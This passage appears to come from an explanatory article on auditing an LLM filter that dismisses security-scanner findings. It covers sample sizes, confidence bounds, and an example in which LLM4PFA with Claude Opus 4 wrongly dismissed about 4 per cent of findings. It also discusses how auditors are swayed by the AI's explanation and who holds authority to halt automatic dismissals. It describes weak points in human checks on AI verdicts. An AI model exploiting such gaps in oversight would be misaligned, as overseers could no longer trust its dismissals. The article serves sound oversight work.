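The filter may have dismissed real flaws even if a sample of its dismissals contains no mistakes. If 299 checks find no mistakes, the team can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the dismissals are wrong, but that could still mean up to about 100 real flaws among 10,000 dismissals. If the checks find three mistakes, the best estimate of the error rate is 1 per cent, with a plausible range from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent.

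An error rate of 1 per cent is a demanding standard. On Tencent's alarms, LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 dismissed about 321 findings, of which about 13, or 4 per cent, were real bugs. At that rate, a sample of 299 dismissed findings would contain about 12 real bugs, and even a sample of 75 would probably contain at least one.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong dismissal. If the engineer in the invented example judged each finding before reading the AI's explanation, they would notice eight in ten wrong dismissals, and 299 checks would have a 91 per cent chance of revealing a mistake. If they read the explanation first, they would notice only four in ten, and the chance would fall to 70 per cent. The team should therefore hide the verdict from the auditor and mix in some findings that the filter kept, because an auditor who sees only dismissals already knows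 the verdict.

The average error rate can be low even when the rate for one type of flaw is high. Suppose 5 per cent of the dismissals concern weak encryption, and one in five of those is wrong. These mistakes would make up 1 per cent of all dismissals, and an overall sample of 299 would contain about 15 encryption findings, about three of them wrongly dismissed. The team might accept that overall rate without noticing that the mistakes were concentrated in one type. Checking 59 dismissed findings of each important type would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake in any given type with an error rate of 5 per cent or more. The team needs a new sample whenever the model or its instructions change, because the old results may no longer apply.

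Auditing a sample shows roughly how many real flaws were wrongly dismissed but finds few of them. If 100 of the 10,000 dismissals are wrong, the sample finds about three. Reviewing every dismissal could find up to 100, but it would take at least 50 hours for each real flaw. Many companies would reasonably decline to spend that long on low-severity bugs in an internal tool. For an image decoder that opens strangers' files, a break-in would be much worse than spending 50 hours per flaw, so the team should have a person check every dismissal there and keep sampling the rest.

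The team should decide before the audit how many mistakes it will tolerate. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain each one away, particularly if the filter is saving thousands of hours. Someone also needs the authority to stop automatic dismissals when the mistakes in the sample exceed that limit, and the team needs enough reviewers to handle the findings that would return to the queue.
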